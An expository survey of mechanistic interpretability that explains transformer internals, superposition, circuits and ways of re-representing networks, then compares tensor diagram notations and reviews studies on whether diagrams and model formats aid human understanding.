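# Understanding deep neural networks: how far notation and representation help

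## What is there to understand in a trained network, and what can a change of representation alter?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple steps. Such networks underlie most present-day artificial intelligence, including the language models behind chatbots. Designers choose the steps, and a training procedure sets the numbers used in them, adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are close to the desired ones. Someone who has the trained network can inspect every number and repeat every calculation, yet still be unable to say why it gives one answer rather than another. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these inner workings. Much of the work consists of finding a form of the network that is easier to understand before trying to interpret it.

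### Inside a transformer

The steps are grouped into layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a table of fixed numbers called weights or parameters, and passes each result through a nonlinearity, a function whose graph is not a straight line. One common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For example, suppose a single unit, or neuron, uses ReLU and has weights 3 and −2. For the inputs 2 and 1, it computes 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4 and outputs 4. For the inputs 1 and 2, it computes 3 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −1 and outputs 0. The outputs, called activations, change with the input even though the weights stay the same. Without the nonlinearity, extra layers would add nothing, because multiplying by two tables in a row is the same as multiplying by a single table.

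Most language models are transformers. Suppose that the text so far is "The boat drifted towards the river bank" and the model has to predict what follows. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, its embedding. The embedding of "bank" is the same here as in a sentence about money. From then on each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, this vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one transformer layer in two lines, which with h for the residual stream come to:

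h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for a set of attention heads that run in parallel, each of which moves information between positions. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at "bank" with the keys at "bank" and every earlier position, and a function called softmax turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one. The head averages the values, weighted by those proportions, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "bank". If the query at "bank" matches the key at "river" well, most of what the head adds at "bank" comes from "river", and later layers can treat "bank" as a riverbank.

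The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are fixed vectors and σ is the nonlinearity. W₁ maps the vector to a larger number of neurons, typically four times the dimension of the residual stream, and W₂ maps the result back to the original size. According to Barez and colleagues, attention heads mainly route and combine information, whereas MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

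The two lines leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block uses it. Most of this step can merge into the neighbouring weights, except for one scaling factor that depends on the input. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at "bank" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 such layers.

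### Why the weights are not enough

This arithmetic is neither secret nor difficult, but we lack an account of what the numbers do together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The transformer had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which expresses quantities as mixtures of waves. Researchers could have read every weight at any time, but they understood the method only in retrospect.

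In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the vision scientist Marr (1982) described the same difficulty in studying the brain. He observed that nobody explains the temperature and pressure of a gas with a separate equation for each particle, and that nobody could understand bird flight by studying only feathers. He held that an information-processing machine needs explaining at three levels. For a cash register, these are what it computes and why (addition, because the order in which goods reach the till should not change the bill), the numerals and procedure it uses, and the physical device. Marr also complained that people could find out whether many AI programs of his day could handle a particular case only by running them, and a person who has only a file of weights is in the same position today.

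Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. This definition makes understanding testable. It is also less demanding than Marr's, since a person could predict a network well without knowing why its method suits the task.

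### Features, circuits and how to test them

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can follow. They repeat a common comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled program. Unlike a compiled program, though, a trained network never had source code, so there may be no tidy original to recover.

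Reverse engineering a network starts by dividing it into parts, but the obvious parts, neurons and attention heads, are poor units of analysis. A single neuron may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and attention heads show the same mixture. Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Their usual working assumption is that a feature is a direction in the space of activations, which may involve many neurons, but Barez and colleagues cite several representations that do not fit this assumption.

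Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, is the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied the idea in very small networks, one of which had to fit five features into two dimensions. The features can be drawn as five arrows spread evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active, the reading along its own arrow is 1, the reading along each neighbouring arrow is about 0.31, and the other two readings are negative, so ReLU can remove them. But if the two features on either side of a third are active, their arrows add up to a vector that points along the third, and the strongest reading belongs to a feature that is absent. Superposition therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

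Large models are under strong pressure to use dimensions efficiently. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions to carry their results. Recovering the features also requires enough dimensions. In the theoretical models that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews, a single matrix that recovers every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number of active features. A slower search for a sparse solution can succeed with a width that grows only in proportion to that number. For large language models, though, superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

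A circuit is a small set of connected parts that together carry out one behaviour. The best-known example continues a repeated pattern, so after A B C A B it predicts C. In a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer matches B to that information and copies C forward as the prediction.

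To find out whether a behaviour depends on such a circuit, researchers use ablation. They remove a part, or fix its activation at zero or at its average, and run the network again. The part is necessary if the behaviour gets worse, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. An ablation that changes nothing doesn't show that the part is unused, because other parts may do the same job. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

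Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network does, either in its outputs or in its internal steps. For example, the explanation "it adds the numbers and subtracts 12 if the sum is too large" would predict every answer of a modular-addition network that has learned the task, but would be wrong about how the network computes those answers.

### Thirty-seven times twelve

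Marr uses numerals to show that the form of a representation matters. He defines a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with the rules for how it does so. The numerals 37, 100101 and XXXVII all stand for the same number, but the first breaks it down into powers of ten and the second into powers of two. Decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and hard to see whether it is a power of two, while binary does the reverse. Marr argued that any representation makes some information explicit by pushing other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover.

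Multiplication illustrates this. To work out 37 × 12 in Arabic numerals, one multiplies 37 by 2 to get 74, writes 37 one place to the left to get 370, and adds the two to get 444. The position of a digit accounts for the factor of ten. In Roman numerals the problem is XXXVII times XII. One can solve it by multiplying each of the six symbols in the first numeral by each of the three in the second, which takes eighteen small products. Multiplying by X gives CCCLXX, and multiplying by each I gives XXXVII. Together, these make CCC L XXXXXXXX VV IIII. Two Vs become an X, five of the nine Xs become an L, two Ls become a C, and the result is CCCCXXXXIIII, or CDXLIV in the shorter style.

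*Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* (2008) modelled addition and multiplication step by step in Roman and Arabic numerals and concluded that the two systems are computationally similar, with trade-offs between the numerals, the procedure and the outside aids a person uses. One such trade-off appears in the example above, where the Roman method takes more steps, but each relies on a very short list of facts (X times X is C, X times V is L), while the Arabic method requires a memorised multiplication table. Marr therefore went too far in thinking that multiplication in Roman numerals was so awkward that it helped explain why the Romans did not develop mathematics. How much a representation helps depends on the task and on what the user already knows.

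The numerals also illustrate, informally, the idea of description length, which is the number of bits needed to state something in a given language. A decimal digit has ten possible values and so takes about 3.3 bits, which means 37 takes about 6.6. The binary form takes 6 bits, and the Roman form, with six symbols from a set of seven, takes about 17. For one thousand, the Roman form is shortest because M takes under 3 bits, while the binary form takes 10 and the decimal form about 13, so no numeral system is shortest for every number. A full list of weights is a complete but very long description of a network, and researchers hope to find a much shorter one that remains faithful.

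The analogy is limited because switching from Roman to Arabic numerals changes how a person multiplies, while writing a network in a new form usually doesn't change how the network runs. In that case, any gain is in the questions the researcher can now answer.

### Five ways to change the form of a network

"Changing the representation" of a network can refer to five different operations, which offer very different guarantees.

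The mildest change of representation is a new notation, such as a diagram in place of an equation. The computation and its parts stay the same, and any correct statement in one notation can be translated into the other. The Bau Lab, a research group that teaches a course on the subject, expects a common notation for the transformer to give students a "unified mental map" for reading other papers, though this is a teacher's expectation and not a measured result. A notation can also hide parts of the computation. The two-line formula for a transformer layer, for example, is easy to take in partly because it leaves out layer normalisation.

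An exact rewriting uses different parts or formulas that compute the same outputs for the same inputs. The usual code for an attention layer stacks the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and show that the product equals a sum of separate contributions:

W_O [r₁; r₂; …] = W_O¹r₁ + W_O²r₂ + …

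Here r₁ is the result of the first head and W_O¹ is its block of the matrix. The stacked form runs efficiently on the hardware, while the sum lets a reader study one head at a time. Another exact rewriting rotates the whole residual stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it. This changes all the numbers in the stream but not the network's behaviour, so a single coordinate of the stream has no special meaning. Some of the most readable exact rewritings would be far too slow to run, and the intermediate values in a rewritten form need not match any in the original.

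An architecture-preserving decomposition keeps the network's layers, weights and nonlinearities and divides them into parts, for instance by splitting a weight matrix into several simpler matrices that add up to it. All the parts together still give the original network. However, the same matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, and parts that add up before a nonlinearity may not add up after it. For example, applying ReLU to 3 + (−2) gives 1, but applying it to 3 and −2 separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. An analyst who keeps only a few parts also loses whatever the others contributed.

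A replacement model only approximates the original. It is a second, more readable model that researchers train to imitate some or all of the original's internal computation. One current method keeps the original attention heads but replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which are built from many rarely active features. Barez and colleagues caution that transcoders only approximate the MLPs, so a circuit found in the replacement may cover only part of the real mechanism. One way to measure how close the approximation is is to compare prediction errors. Suppose the original model has an error of 3.0, the model with the MLPs ablated has 5.0, and the model with transcoders has 3.2. The transcoders have then recovered 1.8 of the 2.0 points that ablation added, or 90 per cent. A high score shows that the outputs are close, but the internal steps may still differ.

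The most drastic option is to train a different network that is readable from the start, for example by forcing most of its weights to zero. Readers can then study the computation directly in the network's own parts. However, the new network may perform the same task differently from the original, so an explanation of it is at best a hypothesis about the original. The new network also usually performs worse. Barez and colleagues note that accuracy falls as sparsity rises, though using a larger network can recover it.

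Two questions apply to all five. The first is how much each helps a person understand a trained network, and on networks of what size. The second is whether any of them, alone or combined, could lead to an understanding of the whole network, or whether some of its computation will always remain unexplained.

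## How do diagram notations write down a network?

A transformer mostly multiplies arrays of numbers, and these multiplications are usually written as formulas with many subscripts. The formulas are hard to follow when a dozen arrays interact and each has three or four axes. In 1971 the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose introduced a way to draw the arrays instead, and several researchers have adapted his drawings, or the ideas behind them, to neural networks. The resulting systems are notations in the strict sense because they change neither the computation nor its parts.

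### Arrays, indices and legs

In machine learning, a tensor is an array of numbers. A vector is a tensor with one axis, a matrix has two (rows and columns), and a stack of matrices has three. An index picks out a position along an axis, so A₁₂ is the number in row 1 and column 2 of A. In the language model GPT-2, the residual stream for a ten-token text is a 10 × 768 matrix. The attention proportions in one layer have three axes, because each of the 12 heads has its own 10 × 10 matrix.

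*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) explains Penrose's drawings to people who study the insides of language models. Each tensor is a shape, such as a circle, with one leg for every index. If a leg of one shape joins a leg of another, the two tensors share that index. The reader multiplies the matching entries for each value of the index and adds up the products, an operation called contraction. The free legs are the indices of the result.

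Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The formula for their product C is

Cᵢₖ = Σⱼ AᵢⱼBⱼₖ

The top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the other three are 22, 43 and 50. In the diagram, A is a circle with legs i and j, and B is a circle with legs j and k. The two j legs join into a single line between the circles, leaving i free on the left and k free on the right. Two free legs mean the result is a matrix. In code, the same operation is `einsum('ij,jk->ik', A, B)`, where einsum is short for Einstein summation. The letters before the arrow label the axes of each input, those after it label the axes of the output, and the function sums over any letter missing from the output.

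If the two free legs are also joined, the circles form a ring. No legs are left, so the result is a single number, the trace of AB, which is 19 + 50 = 69. The trace of BA is 23 + 46, also 69. Proving this equality with subscripts takes a line or two, but in diagram notation both traces are the same ring, because a ring has no first circle.

The advantage of diagrams grows with the number of tensors. One of Taylor's examples multiplies ten tensors and sums over thirteen indices, and a reader of the formula has to match the indices letter by letter. The diagram is a ladder with five rungs and no free legs, so a reader can see at once that the answer is a single number. The ladder also helps the reader plan the calculation. If every leg has length 10, contracting one whole side first creates an intermediate array with five legs and 100,000 numbers, while contracting rung by rung never creates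 one with more than three legs, or 1,000 numbers.

Libraries differ in which einsum instructions they accept. PyTorch, a common neural network library, accepts `'ii->i'` to extract the diagonal of a square matrix, while another library stops with an error. Yang and Shan (2026), in *Formalizing einsum with Named Tensor Notation*, attribute such differences to programmers relying on an intuitive understanding of einsum, which had no formal definition until recently.

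### Giving the axes names

The standard formula for attention is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. *Named Tensor Notation* (Chiang, Rush and Barak, 2021) points out that this formula is ambiguous. It does not specify whether softmax makes the proportions add up to one for each query or for each key, and code that implements the wrong reading may still run.

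For example, suppose a network compares two queries with two keys. The first query has scores of 0 and 1.1, and the second has scores of 0 and 0. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives about 1 and 3 for the first query and 1 and 1 for the second. Dividing by the total for each query correctly gives the first query proportions of 0.25 and 0.75. Dividing by the total for each key gives it 0.5 and 0.75, which add up to 1.25 rather than 1. Both results are 2 × 2 tables, so the computer reports no error.

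Chiang and colleagues remove the ambiguity by naming each axis and attaching the names to the operations. A query has an axis called key, the array of keys has axes seq (for the sequence of tokens) and key, and the array of values has axes seq and val. Attention for one query then has three steps:

1. Contract Q with K over key, and divide by the square root of the length of key.
2. Apply softmax over seq.
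3. Contract the result with V over seq.

The order of the axes no longer matters, so readers don't have to remember whether tokens are rows or columns. If Q gains an axis for the examples in a batch, or all the inputs gain one for attention heads, the same formula still applies, separately to each example or head.

A named tensor cannot have two axes with the same name. Self-attention needs one sequence axis for queries and another for keys, so the author has to rename one of them. *It's All Just Vectorization* (2026) lists this renaming among the drawbacks of named tensors and adds that they fit poorly with Python's scientific libraries, which identify axes by position.

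### A drawing of GPT-2

Taylor draws all of GPT-2 as a tensor diagram, with the residual stream as a vertical backbone. Every shape in Penrose's notation stands for a linear operation, so Taylor shows a nonlinearity by drawing a bubble around part of the diagram. The reader must contract everything inside the bubble to a single tensor before applying the nonlinear function to it, whereas a diagram without bubbles can be contracted in any order.

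The diagram shows which operation acts on which axis. Every weight matrix in a block joins the legs that carry the 768 numbers at a position. Only the attention pattern joins the leg for position in the text, so only attention can move information between tokens. If an analyst holds the pattern computed for one text fixed, the rest of the attention block becomes linear, apart from layer normalisation. The analyst can also replace the leg for the 12 heads with a sum of 12 diagrams, one per head. This rewriting is exact, and Elhage and colleagues made it with block matrices.

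Taylor ends by constructing an induction head, a two-head circuit that continues a repeated pattern. Its second head compares tokens through a matrix that behaves like the identity, so a token matches only itself. Taylor tried the circuit on six random vectors repeated three times, and each position attended to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the same vector.

### Copying and side-by-side data

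Bubbles deal with nonlinearities, but copying is also a problem for Penrose's notation. Two shapes drawn next to each other stand for an outer product, the table of every entry of one tensor times every entry of the other. A vector of length 3 beside a vector of length 4 therefore means a table of 12 numbers, while a program that keeps both vectors in memory stores only 7. Networks constantly keep two vectors in this way, because each block works on one copy of the residual stream while another copy is kept until the block's result is ready.

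In *Neural Circuit Diagrams*, Abbott (2024) draws the axes of a single tensor as adjacent wires and separates one tensor from another with a dashed line. The diagram reads from left to right, and a vertical cut shows the arrays in memory at that moment and their shapes.

If a function applies separately to every item along an axis, the wire for that axis passes over the function's box. Suppose a function turns 3 numbers into 2, and the input is a 4 × 3 matrix. The wire for the axis of length 4 passes over the box, the wire for the axis of length 3 enters it, and a 4 × 2 matrix comes out. The diagrams show softmax the same way, so the reader can see which axis it works on.

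Abbott argues that the drawings in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer omit facts a reader needs, such as which axes the operations work on and where the queries, keys and values come from. The drawings also don't make clear that the queries can come from one text and the keys and values from another of a different length. Many programs also add a fixed vector, called a bias, when they compute queries, keys and values. The 2017 paper doesn't indicate a bias, but Abbott marks it with a plus sign.

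### Diagrams that prove things

Einops is a Python library with short commands for rearranging, repeating and summing the axes of arrays. *Graphical einops* (Wang-Maścianica and Khatri, 2026) turns these commands into diagrams with formal rules, so a series of redrawings counts as a proof. It draws each axis as a tube around the data. A vector of length 37 is one wire inside a tube labelled 37, and a matrix is drawn with one tube inside another.

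Their main rule lets two kinds of operation swap places. The first kind treats every number in the same way, as ReLU does, and appears as a box inside the tube. The second only moves, copies or drops positions, and acts on the tube itself. For example, ReLU turns (3, −2) into (3, 0), and reversing the order of the numbers then gives (0, 3). Reversing first gives (−2, 3), which ReLU also turns into (0, 3).

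This rule gives very short proofs of familiar facts, for instance that shuffling the queries of an attention layer shuffles its outputs in the same way. A harder test concerns masks. A language model must not use later tokens to predict earlier ones, so programmers compute all the scores and set the forbidden ones to −∞ before softmax. An alternative is to give each query its own list of the tokens it may see and run ordinary attention on that list. For the text a, b, c, the lists are [a], [a, b] and [a, b, c]. Wang-Maścianica and Khatri prove that the two programs always agree. Their proof starts from the separate lists and takes ten small redrawings, which come down to the following:

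1. Build the lists by copying the full text once for each query and cutting out the hidden tokens.
2. Move this cut from the keys to the scores. Each score depends on one query and one key, so cutting before or after the comparison makes no difference.
3. Fill the gaps in the scores with −∞ and cut them out again, which changes nothing.
4. Move the second cut past softmax. As e to the power of −∞ is 0, the filled positions get a weight of 0 and leave the other weights unchanged.
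5. Fill the gaps with zeros before the final sum, because adding zeros doesn't change a sum.
6. Stop cutting the values, because any value times a weight of 0 is 0. The weights at the hidden positions are already 0, so cutting and refilling them has no effect and can go too.

This leaves the usual masked program. To check it with numbers, suppose the exponentials of the scores for the query at b are 1, 3 and 4 for a, b and c, and the corresponding values are 10, 20 and 30. Using only the list [a, b], the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, and the output is 17.5. With the mask, the weights are 1/4, 3/4 and 0, which give the same output. If a programmer forgot the −∞ and deleted c after softmax, the weights would be 1/8 and 3/8, and the output would be 8.75. The third step of the proof rules out this error.

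Wang-Maścianica and Khatri also write out every stage of the proof in PyTorch, and they describe the code version as long and difficult to check. The diagrams are shorter. For operations that only rearrange, copy or pad positions, a mechanical procedure can always decide whether two diagrams are equal. This guarantee doesn't cover sums and softmax, which need extra rules like the ones in steps 4 and 5. The program that would do the checking is still unfinished.

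The mask result is useful for engineering. It covers several known methods for speeding up attention by skipping masked positions, and Wang-Maścianica and Khatri used it to predict how much time these methods should save. On artificial data in which each token could attend to only a short stretch of text, the measured speed-up was 73 to 95 per cent of the theoretical maximum. They mention interpretability only as a more speculative application.

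Proofs about tensor programs can also be written in text. Yang and Shan wrote their rules for einsum this way and verified them with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They used named axes, which form an unordered set, so the proofs don't have to keep track of axis order. One of their examples copies a tensor twice along a new axis and then sums over that axis, and the entries in one row come to 540. Summing first and copying afterwards would be faster but gives 270, so the correct rule has to multiply by the length of the axis that disappeared.

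### Steerling-8B in 33 lines

Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, goes back to Penrose's circles and legs and uses them for models whose designers intended them to be readable. Converting a diagram into code is mechanical. The leg labels of each input become the letters before the arrow in einsum, and the labels of the free legs become the letters after it. Barbiero's opening example is the formula

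f = Σᵢ σ(xₖwₖᵣᵢ)tₖᵣᵢⱼ

A reader has to work through the formula's subscripts to notice that the operation processes each feature k of the input separately. In a diagram, the leg for k stays free throughout.

The main case is Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in layer of concepts. Barbiero draws its key components and writes them as 33 lines of PyTorch. The code embeds the tokens, runs one attention head and one MLP, and then scores a supervised and an unsupervised set of concepts. It keeps the highest-scoring concepts in each set and turns them back into vectors. The code leaves out the other attention heads and the axis for batches of texts.

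The listing is short enough that a problem near the end is easy to spot. One line subtracts the concept vectors from the residual stream, and the next adds the same vectors back. Taken literally, the two lines cancel, so the concepts have no effect on the prediction. A model built around concepts presumably uses them in some way that the listing doesn't capture, and a reader would need the original technical report to find out how.

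Barbiero writes that the diagram shows at a glance that Steerling-8B is a residual model, with a direct path from the output back to the first input. This is correct, but transformers in general have such a path. Barbiero acknowledges that nonlinearities, masks and steps such as keeping the top few concepts need improvised symbols, and that diagrams of complete modern architectures quickly become unwieldy. Barbiero suggests pairing small tensor diagrams of the parts with a coarser picture of the whole, such as a probabilistic graphical model, which shows how the main variables depend on one another.

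### What a diagram can establish about learned weights

All these notations describe the architecture, which the network's designers already knew because they chose it. GPT-2's diagram is the same after training as before, when the weights were random. So anything that follows from the diagram alone is true for every setting of the weights.

Such facts can still be useful. In GPT-2, everything a head writes passes through a leg of length 64 before it reaches the 768-dimensional residual stream, so a head can write to at most 64 of those dimensions, however it is trained. Taylor takes this as a reason to hope that many heads work fairly independently. But diagrams of this kind don't show which tokens a head attends to or what information it moves.

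Even the numbers attached to a diagram can mislead. If we double the first column of A and halve the first row of B in the first example, A has rows (2, 2) and (6, 4), and B has rows (2.5, 3) and (7, 8). Half the entries are different, but the diagram and the product (19, 22, 43 and 50) are unchanged. The same freedom allows a rotation of the residual stream, and it exists on any line between two shapes unless something else, such as a nonlinearity, fixes the numbers.

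Taylor designed the induction head example by hand and expects real induction heads to be messier, although Barbiero describes Taylor's work as reverse-engineering trained components. The diagram explains how such a circuit could work, but a researcher has to examine a model's weights and activations to find out whether it contains one.

Taylor would reply that seeing the structure clearly reveals equivalences that are hard to see in other notations, and that these suggest ways to take the network apart. The split into heads is one example. Another is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of outer products, each weighted by a number that gives its importance. For example, the matrix with rows (60, 30) and (40, 20) is the outer product of (3, 2) and (20, 10), so its circle with two legs splits into two unconnected circles with one leg each. For larger matrices,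 keeping only the most important terms gives the best possible approximation with that number of terms.

The reply is fair but incomplete. A diagram can show a researcher where a split is possible, and a split that keeps every term is exact. But whether a few terms are enough depends on the trained numbers, and Taylor agrees that researchers have to check this by experiment. The mathematics also helps less with tensors that have three or more legs, because finding the smallest number of outer products that add up to such a tensor is computationally intractable in general. Researchers usually have to choose the number by hand. As for whether the drawings make this easier to understand, Taylor often wishes that papers used them, but admits that this "may just be my preference".

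## Is there evidence that better notation helps people understand?

People who prefer tensor diagrams, as Taylor does, may prefer them only because they are used to them. A better notation should let people answer questions faster or with fewer mistakes. Researchers have tested other notations for these effects, but on models much simpler than a transformer.

### The same information with less searching

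Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two ways representations can be equivalent. Two representations are informationally equivalent if everything that follows from one also follows from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is just as quick and easy to infer from the other. The numerals 37 and 100101 are informationally but not computationally equivalent, because the binary form shows directly that the number is 32 + 4 + 1, while a reader of the decimal form has to work this out.

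Their simplest example is a pulley problem. A weight hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the other end helps hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, down under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C also helps hold up the second weight. If nothing moves, how heavy is the second weight compared with the first?

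The physics is easy because the tension is the same all along a rope and the forces on each object balance. If the first weight is 1, the first rope has a tension of 1 on both sides of pulley A, so pulley A pulls on the second rope with a force of 2. The second rope therefore has a tension of 2, and it lifts pulley C from both sides with a total force of 4. Pulley C pulls up on the second weight with a force of 4 and the first rope pulls up on it with a force of 1, so the second weight is 5.

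The hard part of this problem is keeping track of what is attached to what, and Larkin and Simon report that everyone they had watched work on it drew a sketch. They modelled how a solver searches for the relevant facts in both versions. In the sentence version, the facts form a list, and the solver goes through it at each of the seven steps, which takes 138 checks in total. The last step takes 31 of these, because the solver has to find both ropes that hold the second weight and make sure there isn't a third. In the diagram version, the facts are grouped by location, so the solver moves from each object to whatever is attached to it and never has more than two places to look. The rules of physics are the same in both versions, so the diagram reduces the work only by making the search shorter.

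A drawing can also show things that a text never mentions. For example, if a text describes only a line crossing two parallel lines, a drawing of it also shows the eight angles this creates.

The same reasoning supports tensor diagrams, in which a reader can follow a line instead of searching a formula for a repeated letter. But the 138 checks are steps in a model of problem solving, and Larkin and Simon didn't time people or count their mistakes on the pulley problem.

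Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences*, questions whether the model is really about diagrams. The model's "diagram" is a set of linked memory slots, and a table listing which parts touch would save just as much searching. People can also use the drawing for purposes that the model ignores, such as finding the lowest weight. Training matters too, because people who have studied geometry can see at once which angles in a drawing must be equal, while beginners have to work it out. Waszek concludes that one can compare representations only together with a particular way of using them.

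Larkin and Simon accept much of this. They suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may not know how to make inferences from them, in which case the diagrams would be of little use to them. Likewise, the ring that proves two traces equal is obvious only to a reader who already knows that joining two legs means summing over an index.

### Diagrams in research papers

In most neural-network papers, researchers draw boxes, circles and arrows as they see fit instead of using Penrose's notation or any other formal one. For *How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems* (2020), Marshall, Freitas and Jay interviewed five doctoral students, four postdoctoral researchers and three data scientists, most of whom worked on language processing. Each interview lasted about an hour and included six diagrams from recent conference papers.

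One common source of confusion was a row of circles standing for a vector. Some participants thought the number of circles was arbitrary, some said they would have to check the text, and one insisted, "If you have four, it means you have four." They also disagreed about whether one diagram was easy to follow. Unexplained symbols frustrated nine of the twelve participants, and ten remarked that there was no standard visual language.

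The participants also wanted different things from a diagram. Eight counted understanding how the system works among their most important uses, but no other use got more than five votes. Their agreement was 0.12 on which uses mattered and 0.09 on which diagrams they liked, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They all thought diagrams were useful, but they had volunteered for a study about diagrams, and the interviewers didn't check whether they had understood the examples. We can therefore learn from the interviews what readers find confusing, but not how often a diagram misleads them or whether a formula would have worked better.

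The diagrams vary just as much. *Structuralist analysis for neural network system diagrams* (Marshall, Jay and Freitas, 2021) sampled 114 papers from language-processing and machine-learning conferences held between 2016 and 2018 and found 40 diagrams of neural networks. No two used the same combination of visual features. Twenty-one didn't give the dimensions of the data, an omission that Abbott's notation is meant to prevent. Only four used mathematical symbols for tensor operations, and none used an established formal diagram language. One person classified all the diagrams, so a second classifier might change some of the counts. An earlier analysis of four examples, *Understanding scholarly Natural Language Processing system diagrams* (Marshall, Jay and Freitas, 2020), found inconsistent or mistaken uses of visual conventions.

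Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021), in *Why scholars are diagramming neural network models*, argue that the lack of a standard diagram style can't be an accident, because copying an existing style would be less work than inventing one. They think that neural networks are complex and have no obviously good way to be drawn, so authors draw whatever they consider most important. One may show how the shape of the data changes, another may follow an example sentence through the network, and a third may enlarge the one component that is new. Even a single figure can be confusing. In one published diagram, two circles stand for two vectors, while three circles elsewhere stand for as many vectors as the sentence has words. Marshall and colleagues note that other branches of engineering soon settled on standard diagrams and suggest that it may be too early for neural networks to do the same. Their explanation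 is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

Some evidence links good diagrams to successful papers. Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021), in *Number and quality of diagrams in scholarly publications is associated with number of citations*, examined all 195 long papers from a 2017 language-processing conference. They scored 119 neural-network diagrams against twelve guidelines drawn from interviews, such as using only one type of arrow for the flow of information. Papers whose diagrams met at least ten of the guidelines tended to have more citations three years later. Only two guidelines, being specific and being understandable without the text, had a statistically significant link with citations on their own. If the twelve tests were independent, two or more such results would occur by chance about one time in eight.

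The study also found that papers with one or two diagrams averaged 26.4 citations if they included a diagram of the whole system and 7.4 if they didn't. However, papers that present a new architecture usually include such a diagram, and other researchers may cite them for the architecture. Researchers who take care over their diagrams may also take care over the rest of their work, and a citation doesn't show that anyone understood the diagram.

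### Experiments with simple models

Experiments on understanding are easier to run with models that fit on a page. Suppose a bank lends only to people who have a high income and no debts. A decision table has a column for each of the four combinations of income and debt, with the decision underneath. A decision tree first separates out applicants with debts, who are refused, and then divides the rest by income. The policy can also be written as the rule "if income is high and there are no debts, lend". All three formats give the same decisions, but they suit different questions. A reader can find out what happens to an applicant with debts in one step from the tree, but has to check two columns of the table. The table makes it easier to confirm that the policy covers every case.

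*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) tested these formats on inexperienced users, who did best with decision tables. In *The comprehension of knowledge bases as a factor of effectiveness*, participants saw the rules of a decision-support program as tables, trees, three-dimensional graphs or numerical weights. Trees had a clear advantage, including in the participants' own ratings of each format's clarity and difficulty. The two experiments used different materials, so their results don't contradict each other. They suggest that the format matters and that the best one depends on the circumstances, as Waszek's argument would lead us to expect.

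Making a model smaller is another way to make it readable, but it isn't a reliable substitute for testing on people. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* criticises judging comprehensibility by size, because this can produce models too simple to be accurate or comprehensible.

The largest of these studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), tested whether seeing inside a model helps people at all. Its preregistered, randomised experiments had 3,800 participants. The models all behaved identically, but some participants could see how the model reached its predictions while others saw a black box, and the number of input features was either small or large.

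In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants who saw the inside of a model with few features were, as expected, better at working out what it would predict. But they were no better at following its advice when it would have helped them. Participants who could see inside the model were also worse at noticing and correcting its sizable mistakes. The researchers think the extra information may have overloaded them.

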